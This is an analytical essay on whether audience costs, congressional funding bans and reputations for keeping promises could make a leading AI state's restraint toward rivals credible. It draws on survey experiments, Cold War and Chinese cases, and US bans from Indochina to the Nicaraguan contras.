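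Experiments on threats have produced similar results. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, which was fielded during the 2016 presidential transition, found that Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for backing down from a threat. This suggests that a president can face audience costs even from his own party. But Trump and Barack Obama could both reduce the punishment by saying that backing down was "in America's interest", and even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this from him. In Japan, *To war or not to war* tested excuses for a government that backs down after China has seized territory. In the December 2021 survey, four excuses worked: the danger of war, the likely casualties, mediation by the United Nations and a case before an international court. Citing the economic cost did not work.

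Real presidents would have a somewhat harder time than the hypothetical ones, because Levy and colleagues presented the new information as fact and gave the president the support of military experts. In a real dispute, members of Congress and former generals might publicly call the intelligence exaggerated. The recovery to 51 percent is therefore probably near the best a president could hope for. Such disputes also suggest a use for a law that lets people outside the executive see the intelligence, since they could tell voters if the president's excuse was false.

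### The result that did not replicate

Quek reported in 2017 that people in an experiment of similar design also punished a leader who broke a commitment to peace. Takei and Paolino (2022), in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, repeated Levy and colleagues' experiment in July and August 2021. They found the usual penalty for backing out but none for backing in. A president who fought after promising to stay out received as much support as one who behaved consistently.

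Takei and Paolino suggest that the importance of consistency may have been overstated, or that its effect may depend on the period or context. Either possibility is a problem for a government that wants to rely on the effect. A promise made today has to hold in a future crisis whose circumstances nobody can specify, and a penalty that appeared in 2014 but not in 2021 could be absent again. The evidence that voters punish empty threats is much firmer, but that punishment doesn't help a frightened rival. It might even leave the rival worse off, because a president who has publicly threatened the rival will find it harder to back down.

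Even if the 12-point penalty is real, it is small compared with the stakes. The penalty is a drop in approval of how a president handled one episode, and people who disapprove may still vote for that president for other reasons. A second-term president cannot run again. Such a president may still care about the party, the rest of the agenda and a place in history, but a leader who expects to be remembered for winning lasting supremacy might accept a bad month in the polls.

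### Whether a legal ban adds to the penalty

Breaking a law might anger voters more than breaking a promise made in a speech, since many people dislike lawbreaking whatever they think of the policy. The closest experiments concern international trade agreements. In *Promises or Policies?* (2012), a draft of an article published in 2014, Chaudoin told about 3,500 Americans that the president had restricted imports of metal brackets from Europe to protect jobs at an American firm. The restrictions had the approval of 68.8 percent of those who heard no argument against them, and 58.0 percent of those who learned that they broke free trade agreements and that Europe would sue at the World Trade Organization. This drop of almost 11 points is close to the 12-point drop that Levy and colleagues found for backing in.

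Chaudoin then divided the respondents by their views on trade. Approval fell by 14 points among people with no opinion, but by only about 5 points among supporters of free trade and 6 among protectionists. Free traders already had a reason to object, and protectionists liked the restrictions too much to care about the agreement. These groups were fairly small, and even the 14-point drop narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a second survey supports the pattern. Chaudoin first asked some people questions that encouraged them to associate trade with unemployment. Learning about the broken agreement then reduced their approval by 2.4 points, compared with about 10 among people who weren't asked those questions.

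Many Americans would have strong feelings about a confrontation with China, so if the pattern carries over, a legal ban would have the most influence on people who weren't following the confrontation closely. Opinions about particular military uses of AI may be less settled. Most voters have no view on whether an AI system should be allowed to penetrate a foreign nuclear command network, so they might be more open to the argument that Congress had forbidden it. That would probably change once a president explained on television why the attack was necessary.

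In a third survey, of about 500 people, Chaudoin compared reasons for objecting to the breach. Some respondents read that the United States would be going back on its word, others that Europe would retaliate, and others that the World Trade Organization's court would find the restrictions illegal. Each version lowered approval by 10 to 12 points. Illegality seemed to matter, but not clearly more than breaking a promise. Every version also mentioned the violated agreements, so the survey doesn't fully separate the legal argument from the others. The retaliation argument would lose its force in the AI case, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage would have little retaliation to fear. An earlier experiment by Tomz, which Chaudoin describes, isolates the legal argument better. People were 17 percent more likely to oppose an embargo on Burma if they heard that it would violate international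 law.

A president who breaks a domestic statute, unlike one who breaks a treaty, defies Congress as well as a foreign government. Researchers disagree about how much voters mind a president acting without Congress. Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner concluded from five survey experiments, published in 2017, that Americans judge such a president mainly by party loyalty and by whether they like the policy. Few respondents objected on constitutional grounds alone. Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski reported in 2018 that presidents do lose support by acting alone, even among people who want the same policy. Neither pair tested an attack on another country. If Christenson and Kriner are right, a president who ignores an authorization requirement will lose little additional support unless members of Congress choose to contest the decision, whereas Reeves and Rogowski's findings imply that ignoring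 the requirement would itself lose the president some support.

### Evidence from real crises

Experiments record what people say after reading a short description of a hypothetical president. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for the same reactions in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They argue that survey questions draw attention to a leader's inconsistency in a way that news coverage may not. They also found that leaders avoid clear commitments and prefer warnings that leave them a way out, and that domestic audiences cared more about a policy's results than about whether it matched earlier statements. They found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader merely for failing to carry out a threat.

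Where audience costs did seem to play a part, the public had wanted a hard line before the leader made any threat. Snyder and Borghard give an example from 1898, when France challenged Britain at Fashoda on the upper Nile. Prime Minister Salisbury published his stern diplomatic letters, which seemed to make it harder for him to back down, but the British public and several ministers were already demanding that France give way. Salisbury would have had trouble retreating even if he had kept the letters private.

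Snyder and Borghard deal only with threats and decline to say whether promises work the same way. If they do, a president who broke a law against AI attacks would lose little public support unless a substantial part of the public already disliked such attacks. Chaudoin's results suggest something similar. A government that wanted voters to hold it to its promise would need to persuade them that restraint was good for them, because most would not defend it just for the sake of consistency.

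The historian Marc Trachtenberg was equally sceptical in a 2012 article, *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis*. He examined about a dozen great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. According to Slantchev's summary, Trachtenberg argues that democratic leaders prefer not to tie their hands, that opponents ignore them when they do, and that other factors explain the outcomes better. The reading notes *Audience costs* quote one example, the Eastern Crisis of 1877–78. Trachtenberg thought it hardly mattered whether domestic opinion would have let Prime Minister Disraeli pull back, because Disraeli did not want to and had made no precise commitment.

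Defenders of the theory reply that such histories draw on an unrepresentative set of cases. Leaders who expect severe punishment for backing down will either carry out a threat or never make it, so the empty threats that do occur tend to be those for which leaders expected little punishment. Kenneth Schultz developed this argument, which implies that audience costs can be powerful and still leave little historical evidence. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and historians can then see what happens to those leaders. They conclude that the public punished a leader for backing down in the Iran hostage crisis but not in the Suez crisis of 1956.

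Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share some of the doubts about the theory but think that reconstructing decisions from historical records is a poor way to test it. Slantchev's *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (2012) objects that Trachtenberg overlooked later versions of the theory and that the evidence from many of the cases is unpersuasive. To get around the selection problem, *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates each country's audience costs statistically from the disputes that countries start, join and avoid. It finds that a free press and the rules for appointing or removing an executive are important determinants of these costs. It also finds that larger audience costs would make the world more peaceful, but would encourage a country that has them to start disputes because it could bargain harder.

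Selection should affect promises of restraint as well. Presidents who expect trouble for breaking them will keep them or word them vaguely, so history may contain few clear breaches by leaders who had much to lose. Levy and colleagues mention two presidents who "backed in", meaning that they went to war after indicating they would not. Abraham Lincoln said in his first inaugural address that "there will be no invasion" of the South, and sent an army into Virginia a few months later. Woodrow Wilson campaigned in 1916 on having kept the United States out of the First World War and entered it in 1917. Lincoln won re-election in 1864, but he could point out that the Confederates had fired first, at Fort Sumter, and Wilson could cite German attacks on shipping. Neither case is much evidence of how voters would treat a president who attacks without provocation, but both show how easily a president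 can find a reason to break such a promise.

Even if audience costs are real, they may do little to reassure rivals about AI. *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems* argues that such costs should help mainly when states fight because they misjudge each other's resolve. Its statistical test finds that audience costs reduce the likelihood of conflict only when commitment problems are not the dominant concern, and fear of a future AI lead is mostly a commitment problem. The finding doesn't rule out a special penalty for breaking a promise of restraint, which would make the promise itself more credible, but it suggests that being answerable to voters has not solved commitment problems in past disputes.

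### The AI case itself

No study appears to have tested how voters react when their government makes a promise about AI to a rival and then breaks it to their own country's advantage. The scenarios studied so far differ from that case in almost every respect. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, the president promises to stay out of a foreign war and then enters it to help the victim of an invasion. That promise is addressed to Americans at least as much as to anyone abroad, and the victim presumably welcomes the president's decision to break it. A president who broke a promise about AI to a rival would harm the state that had relied on it.

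Voters might find it morally much worse for a leader to betray a country that had kept its side of a bargain than to rescue an invaded country after promising to stay out. A later survey by Levy and colleagues asked whether the president had acted morally, and respondents gave lower marks for inconsistency, though the drop was smaller when the president had promised to stay out and then intervened. But Levy and colleagues did not tell respondents how the intervention ended, and an AI attack that succeeded in days without American casualties could be popular. The public might also learn of the attack only afterwards, or never be sure that it had happened.

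An experiment could separate these possibilities fairly cheaply. It would describe the same AI attack to every respondent but vary whether the president had said nothing, promised restraint in a speech or signed a law forbidding such attacks. It could also vary whether the attack succeeded, whether the president claimed an emergency and whether Congress objected. Comparing the speech with the law would show how much a statute adds to voters' punishment of the president, which existing studies cannot do.

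Most of the evidence is also American. If China became the AI leader, voters could not remove its government, but elites might. *Autocratic Audience Costs* (Weeks 2008) argues that elites in many non-democracies can punish leaders who back down, and that scholars have underestimated how much these leaders face such punishment. Using too much force after promising restraint is a different case, and opinion surveys are unlikely to show whether senior party officials would punish a Chinese leader for it.

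## What a foreign rival sees and believes

A law that would ruin any president who broke it does nothing for peace if the rival doesn't know about it or doesn't believe it would be enforced. In Patell and Guest's game, the rival observes the penalty perfectly. Real governments have to infer it from newspapers, embassy cables and intelligence reports about a political system that may be nothing like their own, and they may not try very hard. Trachtenberg argues that Khrushchev gave little serious thought to American domestic politics during the Cuban missile crisis.

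### Whether people abroad expect the penalty

*Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey that gave 1,404 Americans a scenario in which a fictional Country A wants the United States to close a military base in a neighbouring country. Country A's leader threatens to remove the base by force in some versions and makes no threat in others. Either way, the United States keeps the base and Country A does nothing. Respondents then guessed whether the people of Country A approved of how their leader had handled the situation.

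They expected approval to be 28.6 points lower after the empty threat. The expected drop was 27.1 points if Country A was a democracy and 30.0 if it was a dictatorship, but the difference was not statistically significant. The threat itself made people more likely to expect an attack, by about 22 points for the democracy and 24 for the dictatorship. These results support the theory more than a 2016 experiment by Quek, which Takei and colleagues cite. In that experiment, players with more resolve paid more to show it, but the people watching them did not find their threats more credible.

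The result is hard to apply to promises of restraint because it concerns threats. Nobody has asked people in a threatened country whether a foreign public would punish its leader for attacking after promising not to, and they might well expect that public to approve. The respondents were also ordinary citizens, whereas a few officials with their own sources and prejudices would decide whether to launch a preventive attack.

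The lack of a difference between democracy and dictatorship weakens the case that a state's constitution will make it believable to a rival. If people don't find a foreign leader more believable for having to face elections, a clause in a spending bill is unlikely to persuade them much. But the type of government was only one detail in a short story about an unnamed country, and officials who follow a real rival for years probably notice more.

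### A reputation for keeping assurances

A rival that can't judge the leading state's laws can still look at whether that state has kept its earlier promises. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested how much such a record matters. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. In the crisis, China demands that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatens to pressure American forces if the United States refuses and promises peaceful relations if it agrees. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. All read that China had divided another group of islands with Vietnam in 2020, but some were told it had since kept to the deal and others that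 it had pressed Vietnam for more.

Chinese superiority made respondents believe the threat more, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and the promise less, by 0.18 points. When China had kept its deal with Vietnam, respondents believed the promise more, by 0.34 points, and were about 13 percent less willing to resist the demand. Their belief in the threat did not measurably change. Cebul and colleagues found no evidence that a good record helped China less when it was strong than when it was weak.

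Taken at face value, this means keeping one bargain can more than make up for the distrust that superior power creates. An AI leader could therefore start building a record now by obeying smaller limits while rivals can still check that it does. But the superiority in the experiment was an advantage in one region, far less than the ability to disarm a great power. Cebul and colleagues also point out that a good record mainly settles doubts about what a state wants. It does less to solve a commitment problem, where a ruined reputation is one more penalty that has to outweigh the gains from breaking the promise.

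Their historical examples reflect badly on the United States. According to research by Thomas Christensen that they cite, Mao Zedong dismissed all later American promises of restraint after American forces crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea in 1950. Muammar al-Gadhafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme after 2003, having sought and received assurances that Washington would not press for a change of regime, but in 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his government. Any leader weighing an American promise about AI will know what happened to Gadhafi. Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that coercion by strong states succeeds only about a third of the time, because the targets expect punishment even if they comply. A talk at the American Academy in Berlin (2026) described American foreign policy as increasingly embracing unpredictability, which makes the record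 even harder to interpret.

Even a good reputation may not last after the leaders who earned it leave office. After defeating Austria and France, Otto von Bismarck took no Austrian territory and tied Germany into a series of treaties, and for about twenty years Russia and France did not ally against it. His successors did not maintain that reputation. A statute is supposed to help with this problem because it remains law after the leader leaves.

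How much a state loses by breaking its word depends on the audience. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, told 1,515 Americans that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of them also read that this could be seen as a breach of an earlier commitment, China's to a "peaceful rise" or Japan's to military restraint. The build-up was the same in every version, so the experiment isolates the effect of the broken promise better than Cebul and colleagues' experiment, in which a China with a bad record had also behaved more aggressively.

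| Share who would believe the country's future commitments | No mention of a broken commitment | Broken commitment mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| China | 31% | 13% |
| Japan | 84% | 79% |

China lost 18 points and Japan about 5. Japan's loss was not statistically significant on this measure, but it was on a finer four-point scale. These results warrant some caution, because only 17 percent of those who had read about China's commitment to a peaceful rise answered correctly when asked afterwards whether the story had mentioned it. Many apparently took "committed" to refer to China's current behaviour. The effect is about the same size among those who answered correctly, but there were only 65 of them.

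Americans see China as a rival and Japan as an ally, and they seem to forgive an ally much more easily. If other countries' citizens reason in the same way, a United States that broke a promise to Beijing would lose the most credibility in Beijing, where it had little to start with, and the least among the allies whose cooperation it needs. In the experiment, China's broken commitment hurt its credibility, but respondents who had learned of it were just as willing as the others to have their government work with China on international issues. So a foreign rival should not count on outrage in third countries to make a leading AI state keep its promises.

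### What leaders and their intelligence agencies look at

Officials read signals differently from survey respondents, and differently from one another. A 2013 article by the political scientist Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how American officials under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term judged Soviet intentions, and how British officials judged Nazi Germany's. Intelligence agencies relied mostly on counts of the adversary's weapons. Political leaders relied on their existing beliefs about the adversary and their impressions from meeting its leaders, and they often disagreed about which of its actions revealed its intentions.

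The end of the Cold War is the most useful of these cases, because one of the signals was a set of domestic limits on power. In the summer of 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev proposed competitive elections with secret ballots, term limits for elected officials, an independent judiciary, and freedom of speech and the press. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, considered the proposals "nothing short of revolutionary in the Soviet context", and many people in the Reagan administration took them as a sign that the changes were irreversible. Constitutional plans can evidently influence a foreign audience. But the administration also had other reasons to be persuaded. Soviet troops had begun to leave Afghanistan that spring, and Reagan had met Gorbachev at four summits and had come to like him.

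Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until 1987, saw the same events and did not change his mind. He wrote in 1990 that neither the treaty removing medium-range missiles nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that the Soviet Union had given up its "long-term aggressive designs". The intelligence agencies were slow for a different reason. Gorbachev announced large cuts to Soviet forces in Eastern Europe in December 1988, but American estimates of the military balance did not change until late 1989, after the cuts had begun.

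An intelligence agency that works like this would assess a leading AI state by its chips, data centres and hacking units, and would give a new statute little weight until something physical changed. The rival's political leaders might care more about the statute if it fitted their existing beliefs. A leader of Weinberger's temperament would call it a trick, or attribute it to domestic politics with no bearing on foreign policy. Yarhi-Milo expects hawks to explain away reassuring acts in both ways.

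The second explanation would often be correct, because a limit that lasts will be one that serves somebody's interests at home. The more it serves them, the less it shows about goodwill towards China. In principle this shouldn't matter, since China only has to believe that Congress will guard its own powers, not that Congress wishes it well. But it is much less certain that a frightened and suspicious government would draw that distinction.

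Personal impressions can also mislead. Neville Chamberlain and other British ministers repeatedly relied on Adolf Hitler's private assurances when judging what he would do next. A rival's leader might trust a charming president who faces no legal limits, or ignore a sound law because a summit went badly.

The Reagan case suggests an easy way to make a ban more reassuring. Reagan gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and was impressed when some of them received exit permits, although Moscow gave up very little by issuing them. He had asked for something specific and got it. A leading AI state drafting a ban could similarly ask its rival which use of AI it fears most, perhaps an attack on the rival's nuclear command network, and name that use in the statute.

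These cases are only indirect evidence about domestic law. Yarhi-Milo left out public statements that create audience costs because scholars usually connect them with crises. The observers were all American or British. The cases also concern how governments judge an adversary's intentions, whereas a good legal barrier is meant to hold even when intentions are bad.

### Congress as seen from Beijing

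Chinese specialists have long known that Congress matters. Sun, Wang and Zhao (2003), in *U.S.Research on*, an article in Fudan University's journal, called it "the core of the U. S. political system" and treated studying it as crucial to understanding U.S.-China relations. They would notice an American law restricting the use of AI.

Rivals' beliefs about what Congress wants are a bigger problem. Gong (2023), a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies in Beijing, describes a hawkish consensus on China that unites both parties and both branches of government, and says Congress plays a crucial and negative part in it. American observers largely agree about Congress. Sutter (2024) argues in *Congress Ensures Continuity in US Policy Toward China and Taiwan* that it played the central role in driving the harder American line of the preceding six years. By 2025, according to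 The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, Congress's stance was increasingly at odds with a White House that favoured engagement.

Chen, who studied Chinese analysts' views of America from the mid-1990s onward, found that their understanding of the country was improving but their opinions were becoming less diverse. They were converging on the view that American policy was hegemonic and intended to contain a rising China. Better knowledge of American institutions had not made them more trusting. However, published work of this kind may reflect what a scholar can safely print more than what the leadership thinks.

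Beijing might therefore see a rule that the president must get Congress's consent before attacking as a promise to consult the more hostile of the two branches. That would exaggerate the danger of the rule itself, because an extra veto can't make an attack easier, even if a hawkish Congress never used it. But Congress can also repeal the rule, and it can push a reluctant president to attack.

In 1995, China saw the White House go back on a private assurance after Congress opposed it. The Clinton administration had assured Chinese leaders that a visit by Lee Teng-hui, the president of Taiwan, would be contrary to American policy, as Ross recounts in *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation*. Both houses of Congress then voted almost unanimously for a resolution that Lee should be allowed to come. The Senate's version had 52 sponsors, including the leaders of both parties, according to the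 Congressional Record (1995). The resolution had no legal force, but the White House approved the visa on 22 May. Lee spoke at Cornell University in June, and China later fired missiles into shipping lanes near Taiwan.

Beijing could conclude from this that a president's private assurance is unreliable when Congress disagrees, which is a reason to prefer a statute to a speech. It could also conclude that Congress is the branch that undoes promises, although the executive has broken some on its own. Ross notes that in 1992 the George H. W. Bush administration violated a 1982 pledge to reduce arms sales to Taiwan.

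China has also seen an American statute on foreign policy endure. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979, in what the Hoover Institution describes as active resistance to the White House, and the act is still in force after eight presidents. Chinese leaders detest it, but it has given them nearly half a century of evidence that a law can shape how American presidents treat China. That evidence is probably more useful to an American negotiator than any theory of audience costs. The comparison is imperfect because the act has always had strong supporters in Washington, whereas a law protecting China from American AI would still have to win them.

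Present and former officials told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that in 1995 Washington could perhaps have avoided the crisis by settling its policy, sticking to it and explaining it to both China and Taiwan. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy can similarly show a rival that Washington's intentions haven't changed, and let Washington find out whether the rival believes its commitments. They also warn that a new limit can alarm those it is meant to reassure. If the Pentagon suddenly tightened its rules for weapons derived from AI, for example, foreign governments might conclude that such weapons were about to arrive.

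A foreign government that sees American AI companies as an arm of the state, as Chinese military researchers have, may not believe that a company could act as an independent check on Washington. If a system runs only when both the defence department and the developer agree, such a government would treat the two approvals as one. Nor can any law show a foreign government that there is no undisclosed system in a data centre it doesn't know about.

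### If a one-party state led

Suppose instead that China had the lead and Washington was deciding whether to wait. American officials would look for someone in China who could stop the leadership from breaking a promise, whether among the public, the party elite or state institutions.

Public opinion does matter somewhat. Takei and colleagues cite several experiments as evidence that audience costs exist in China. In a 2019 study, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe found that Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of vague, tough talk even when the government didn't act on it. In a 2018 article on an island dispute, Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston found that Chinese leaders could reduce public opposition to backing down by justifying it in certain ways. These findings concern backing down from threats, not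 launching attacks, and a government that controls the news could present an attack as self-defence.

The party elite is a more plausible check. Weeks's 2008 article sets out three conditions under which elites can create audience costs without elections. The elites must be able to coordinate against the leader, they must dislike what the leader did, and foreigners must be able to see that the elites might act. Weeks found that democracies had no significant advantage over most autocracies in making threats believable. The exceptions are mainly regimes in which one person controls the careers and security services that everyone else depends on.

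China now looks closer to that exception than it did in 2008. According to the Asan Forum's *US Resolve to Defend America against Serious Chinese Challenges*, Xi Jinping achieved "unchallenged control" of the party-state at the October 2022 party congress, after ten years of effort. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, one of two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces. If the leader can remove the second tier of command, foreigners can't treat those officers as having an independent veto. The visibility condition is also hard to meet in a system that keeps its leaders' disagreements secret.

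China uses domestic statutes to send messages abroad, and the Anti-Secession Law of 2005 is the clearest example. The National People's Congress, the country's legislature, passed it without a vote against. Under its eighth article, the state "shall employ non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, if major events occur that would lead to secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are "completely exhausted". The cabinet and the Central Military Commission decide when to act and then report to the legislature. The law commits China to use force, but its conditions are vague enough for the leadership to interpret as it likes. A similar statute could restrain AI instead of committing the state to use force, but it would still need a body able to block the leadership's decisions.

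No Chinese state body has clear power to refuse the Communist Party, least of all on military matters. The party commands the People's Liberation Army, and Xi chairs both the party's military commission and its state counterpart, which have the same members. A statute would bind the army only as long as the party wanted it to.

Washington would also remember that China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018. The 1982 constitution had limited the president to two consecutive terms, one of the few written limits on a Chinese leader that foreigners could easily observe. State media published the party's proposal to remove it on 25 February, and the legislature approved the change on 11 March by 2,958 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions. A foreign government relying on the limit would have had two weeks' warning. The limit had never covered the more powerful posts of party leader and chairman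 of the military commission, so even before the vote it restrained a leader less than it seemed to.

Outsiders might believe a deeper reform that spread power among people the leader could not dismiss, as some of Reagan's officials believed Gorbachev's reforms. But the party would have to give up its monopoly on power, a far larger concession than a limit on AI. A narrower option is a limit that the leadership wants for its own safety. Xi has every reason to prevent a general or a faction from using a powerful AI system alone, so foreigners could readily believe in rules requiring several officials to approve its use. Like the locks on nuclear warheads, though, such rules would guard against a rogue commander but not against an order from the top.

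Washington could most easily believe the limits it could see in China's equipment. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. No court or legislature enforces the promise. Many foreign analysts still gave it some credit, because for decades China kept a small arsenal and was widely thought to store its warheads apart from its missiles. In 2021, satellite images showed several hundred new missile silos under construction in China's western and northern deserts. China still repeats the pledge, but American officials now trust it less.

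## Laws that ban a use or cut off its money

Congress publishes its laws, so a foreign government can read an American ban on some military use of AI far more easily than it can learn what happens inside the Chinese leadership. It can also look at how earlier bans turned out. Since 1973 Congress has forbidden American forces to fight in Indochina, stopped aid to rebels in Angola and Nicaragua, and restricted work on three kinds of weapon. Presidents mostly obeyed these laws while they were in force, but few lasted ten years, and in one case White House staff secretly worked around the law.

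### How a ban takes effect

The simplest ban names an official and an action that official may not take. Congress is on firmer legal ground if it also denies money for the action. Presidents often argue that lawmakers may not tell the commander in chief how to fight, but the Constitution allows no money to leave the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it. If Congress denied all funds for AI-run attacks on foreign nuclear command networks, the Pentagon could not lawfully pay the staff, the contractors or the electricity bill for one. Depending on its wording, the ban may cover only money from the bill that contains it or also money from every other law.

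Enforcement starts with the officials who approve payments. They can be personally liable for illegal ones, which gives them a reason to refuse suspicious requests. The Antideficiency Act makes it a crime to knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided, punishable by up to two years in prison, but no official is known to have gone to prison for it. Federal prosecutors answer to the president, who can also pardon anyone they convict. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for their official acts. The law therefore mainly deters subordinates who expect a hostile administration to take office before the time limit on prosecution, usually five years, runs out.

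Courts are unlikely to stop a forbidden operation that is already under way. In 1973 Representative Elizabeth Holtzman and several Air Force officers sued to end the bombing of Cambodia. A trial judge ruled in their favour, and Justice William Douglas let the order take effect, but the rest of the Supreme Court reversed Douglas the same day. An appeals court then dismissed the case as a political question. Since a 1997 Supreme Court decision, individual members of Congress usually cannot sue the executive merely for ignoring their votes. A foreign government that the law protected would be even less likely to get a hearing.

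How long a ban lasts depends on where Congress puts it. A clause in an annual spending bill normally expires with the fiscal year unless both houses vote to renew it and the president signs the renewal. A ban in a permanent statute stays in force until Congress repeals it. Its opponents have to pass a repeal in the House, win the 60 votes that the Senate usually requires to end debate, and send the bill to the president. A rival should therefore value a permanent clause much more than an annual one with identical wording.

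The six American bans ended in different ways.

| What Congress restricted | Period | How the ban ended |
|---|---|---|
| US combat in Indochina | From August 1973 | Communist victories in 1975 left little for it to restrain |
| Aid to armed groups in Angola | 1976–85 | Congress repealed it |
| Aid to the Nicaraguan rebels | 1982–86, in several versions | Congress voted new military aid |
| Anti-satellite tests | 1985–88 | It lapsed after the Air Force gave up the weapon |
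| Nuclear tests | From 1992, with a full ban from late 1996 | India's tests lifted it automatically in 1998 |
| Research on low-yield nuclear weapons | 1993–2003 | Congress repealed it |

### Indochina and Hanoi's judgement

American troops left Vietnam under the Paris agreement of January 1973. Richard Nixon had privately promised South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, that the United States would respond "with full force" if North Vietnam broke the agreement, and American aircraft kept bombing Cambodia. In June Congress voted to cut off money for the bombing immediately. Nixon vetoed the bill and the House failed to override him, but the fiscal year was about to end, and lawmakers could attach the same clause to the bills that kept the government running. Nixon accepted a cut-off date of 15 August. After that, the government could not spend money on American combat "in or over or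 from off the shores of" North Vietnam, South Vietnam, Laos or Cambodia.

The bombing stopped on the date set by the law. The president wanted to continue and claimed the constitutional power to do so, but he gave way because Congress controlled money he needed for everything else. Of the six cases, this is the best evidence that a funding ban can halt a military operation already in progress.

Hanoi's leaders spent much of late 1974 discussing whether the Americans would come back. According to a memoir by General Van Tien Dung, who commanded the final offensive, they considered Watergate and Nixon's resignation, the quarrels within the American government, the recession and the decline in aid to Saigon. The party leader, Le Duan, concluded that the United States, having left, could hardly return. North Vietnamese forces then tested this conclusion by attacking Phuoc Long, a province north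 of Saigon, and took its capital in early January 1975. Washington protested but did not bomb. The main offensive began in March, and Saigon fell on 30 April.

It is hard to say how much the law contributed to this judgement, because the war-weariness that produced the law also led Hanoi to expect that American forces would not return. Congress cut military aid to South Vietnam from more than $2 billion in fiscal 1973 to $700 million in fiscal 1975, and lawmakers who wouldn't pay for South Vietnamese ammunition were unlikely to support new American bombing. Watergate also weakened Nixon during the fight over the ban, and then removed a president whom Hanoi considered capable of sudden escalation. Henry Kissinger later argued that Watergate and Congress together destroyed the administration's ability to enforce the agreement. Sceptics reply that the public would not have tolerated another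 air war even under a popular president.

The law probably added a delay. Nixon or Gerald Ford could otherwise have ordered bombing and argued with Congress afterwards. Under the law, either president would have needed a public vote first or would have had to break the law openly, and Hanoi would probably have had some warning. Hanoi did not rely on the statute alone, though. It tried a limited attack, on Phuoc Long, before risking a large one. A rival of an AI leader could not safely run a similar test, because it would have to provoke a small AI attack to find out whether a law against large ones would hold.

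The case also shows that a convincing ban can endanger allies. The ban reassured Hanoi that American bombers would stay away, and Hanoi took advantage of this to conquer South Vietnam, an American ally. An AI ban that forbade only unprovoked attacks, and still allowed retaliation and the defence of allies, would carry less of this risk, but a president could more easily justify an attack by claiming it was defensive.

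A smaller episode two weeks after the fall of Saigon is in some ways closer to the AI case. Cambodia's new rulers seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*, and Ford sent marines to an offshore island and aircraft to bomb targets on the mainland. The funding ban covered combat in and off Cambodia, but Ford relied on a constitutional power to rescue American citizens. The operation was over within days, and few members of Congress objected. The ban had ended a long and unpopular bombing campaign, but it did not prevent this short and popular operation, and an AI attack might be over even sooner.

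### Angola and Nicaragua

In 1975 the CIA spent about $32 million on two armed movements fighting for control of Angola against a third, the MPLA, which had Soviet weapons and Cuban troops. Congress stopped the money that winter, and in June 1976 an amendment by Senator Dick Clark of Iowa made the ban permanent. It banned any assistance that would even indirectly help anyone conduct military operations in Angola, unless Congress expressly authorized it.

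The law held, at least for direct American aid. In 1978 officials of the Carter administration approached Clark about getting arms to UNITA, one of the two movements, through a third country, and Clark refused. Allegations persisted that Washington encouraged other governments to help UNITA. Ronald Reagan asked Congress to repeal the ban in 1981. The Senate agreed, but the House refused until July 1985, when it voted for repeal by 236 to 185. Within months the CIA was arming UNITA again.

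Angola's government responded to the repeal by breaking off talks with Washington that same month. There is less evidence that the ban had reassured it while in force. Cuba kept tens of thousands of soldiers in Angola throughout, largely because South Africa kept invading from the south, and an American law could not restrain South Africa. Similarly, an American AI ban might do little to reassure a rival that also feared a US ally with access to the same systems, but the rival might still be alarmed if Congress repealed the ban.

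The US executive looked for ways around the limits on aid to Nicaraguan rebels from the start. Representative Edward Boland's first amendment, which the House passed by 411 votes to 0 in December 1982, barred the CIA and the Pentagon from spending money "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua". The administration replied that its own purpose was to stop arms reaching rebels in El Salvador, and it went on paying the Nicaraguan rebels, known as the contras, who plainly did want to overthrow the government. Congress then capped the money. After it emerged that the CIA had mined Nicaraguan harbours, a new version in October 1984 barred the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency or entity "involved in intelligence activities" from giving support that would have the effect of aiding the contras, whatever its purpose.

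White House officials decided that the ban did not cover the staff of the National Security Council. Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North, a staff member, organized a private network with its own aircraft to supply the contras. Saudi Arabia contributed $32 million. Private donors also contributed, and secret arms sales to Iran provided at least $3.8 million. When members of Congress asked about press reports in 1985, the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, assured them in writing that the staff was obeying the law. The scheme collapsed in the autumn of 1986, after Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of the supply planes and a Lebanese magazine reported the sales to Iran. By then Congress had already agreed to give the contras $100 million openly.

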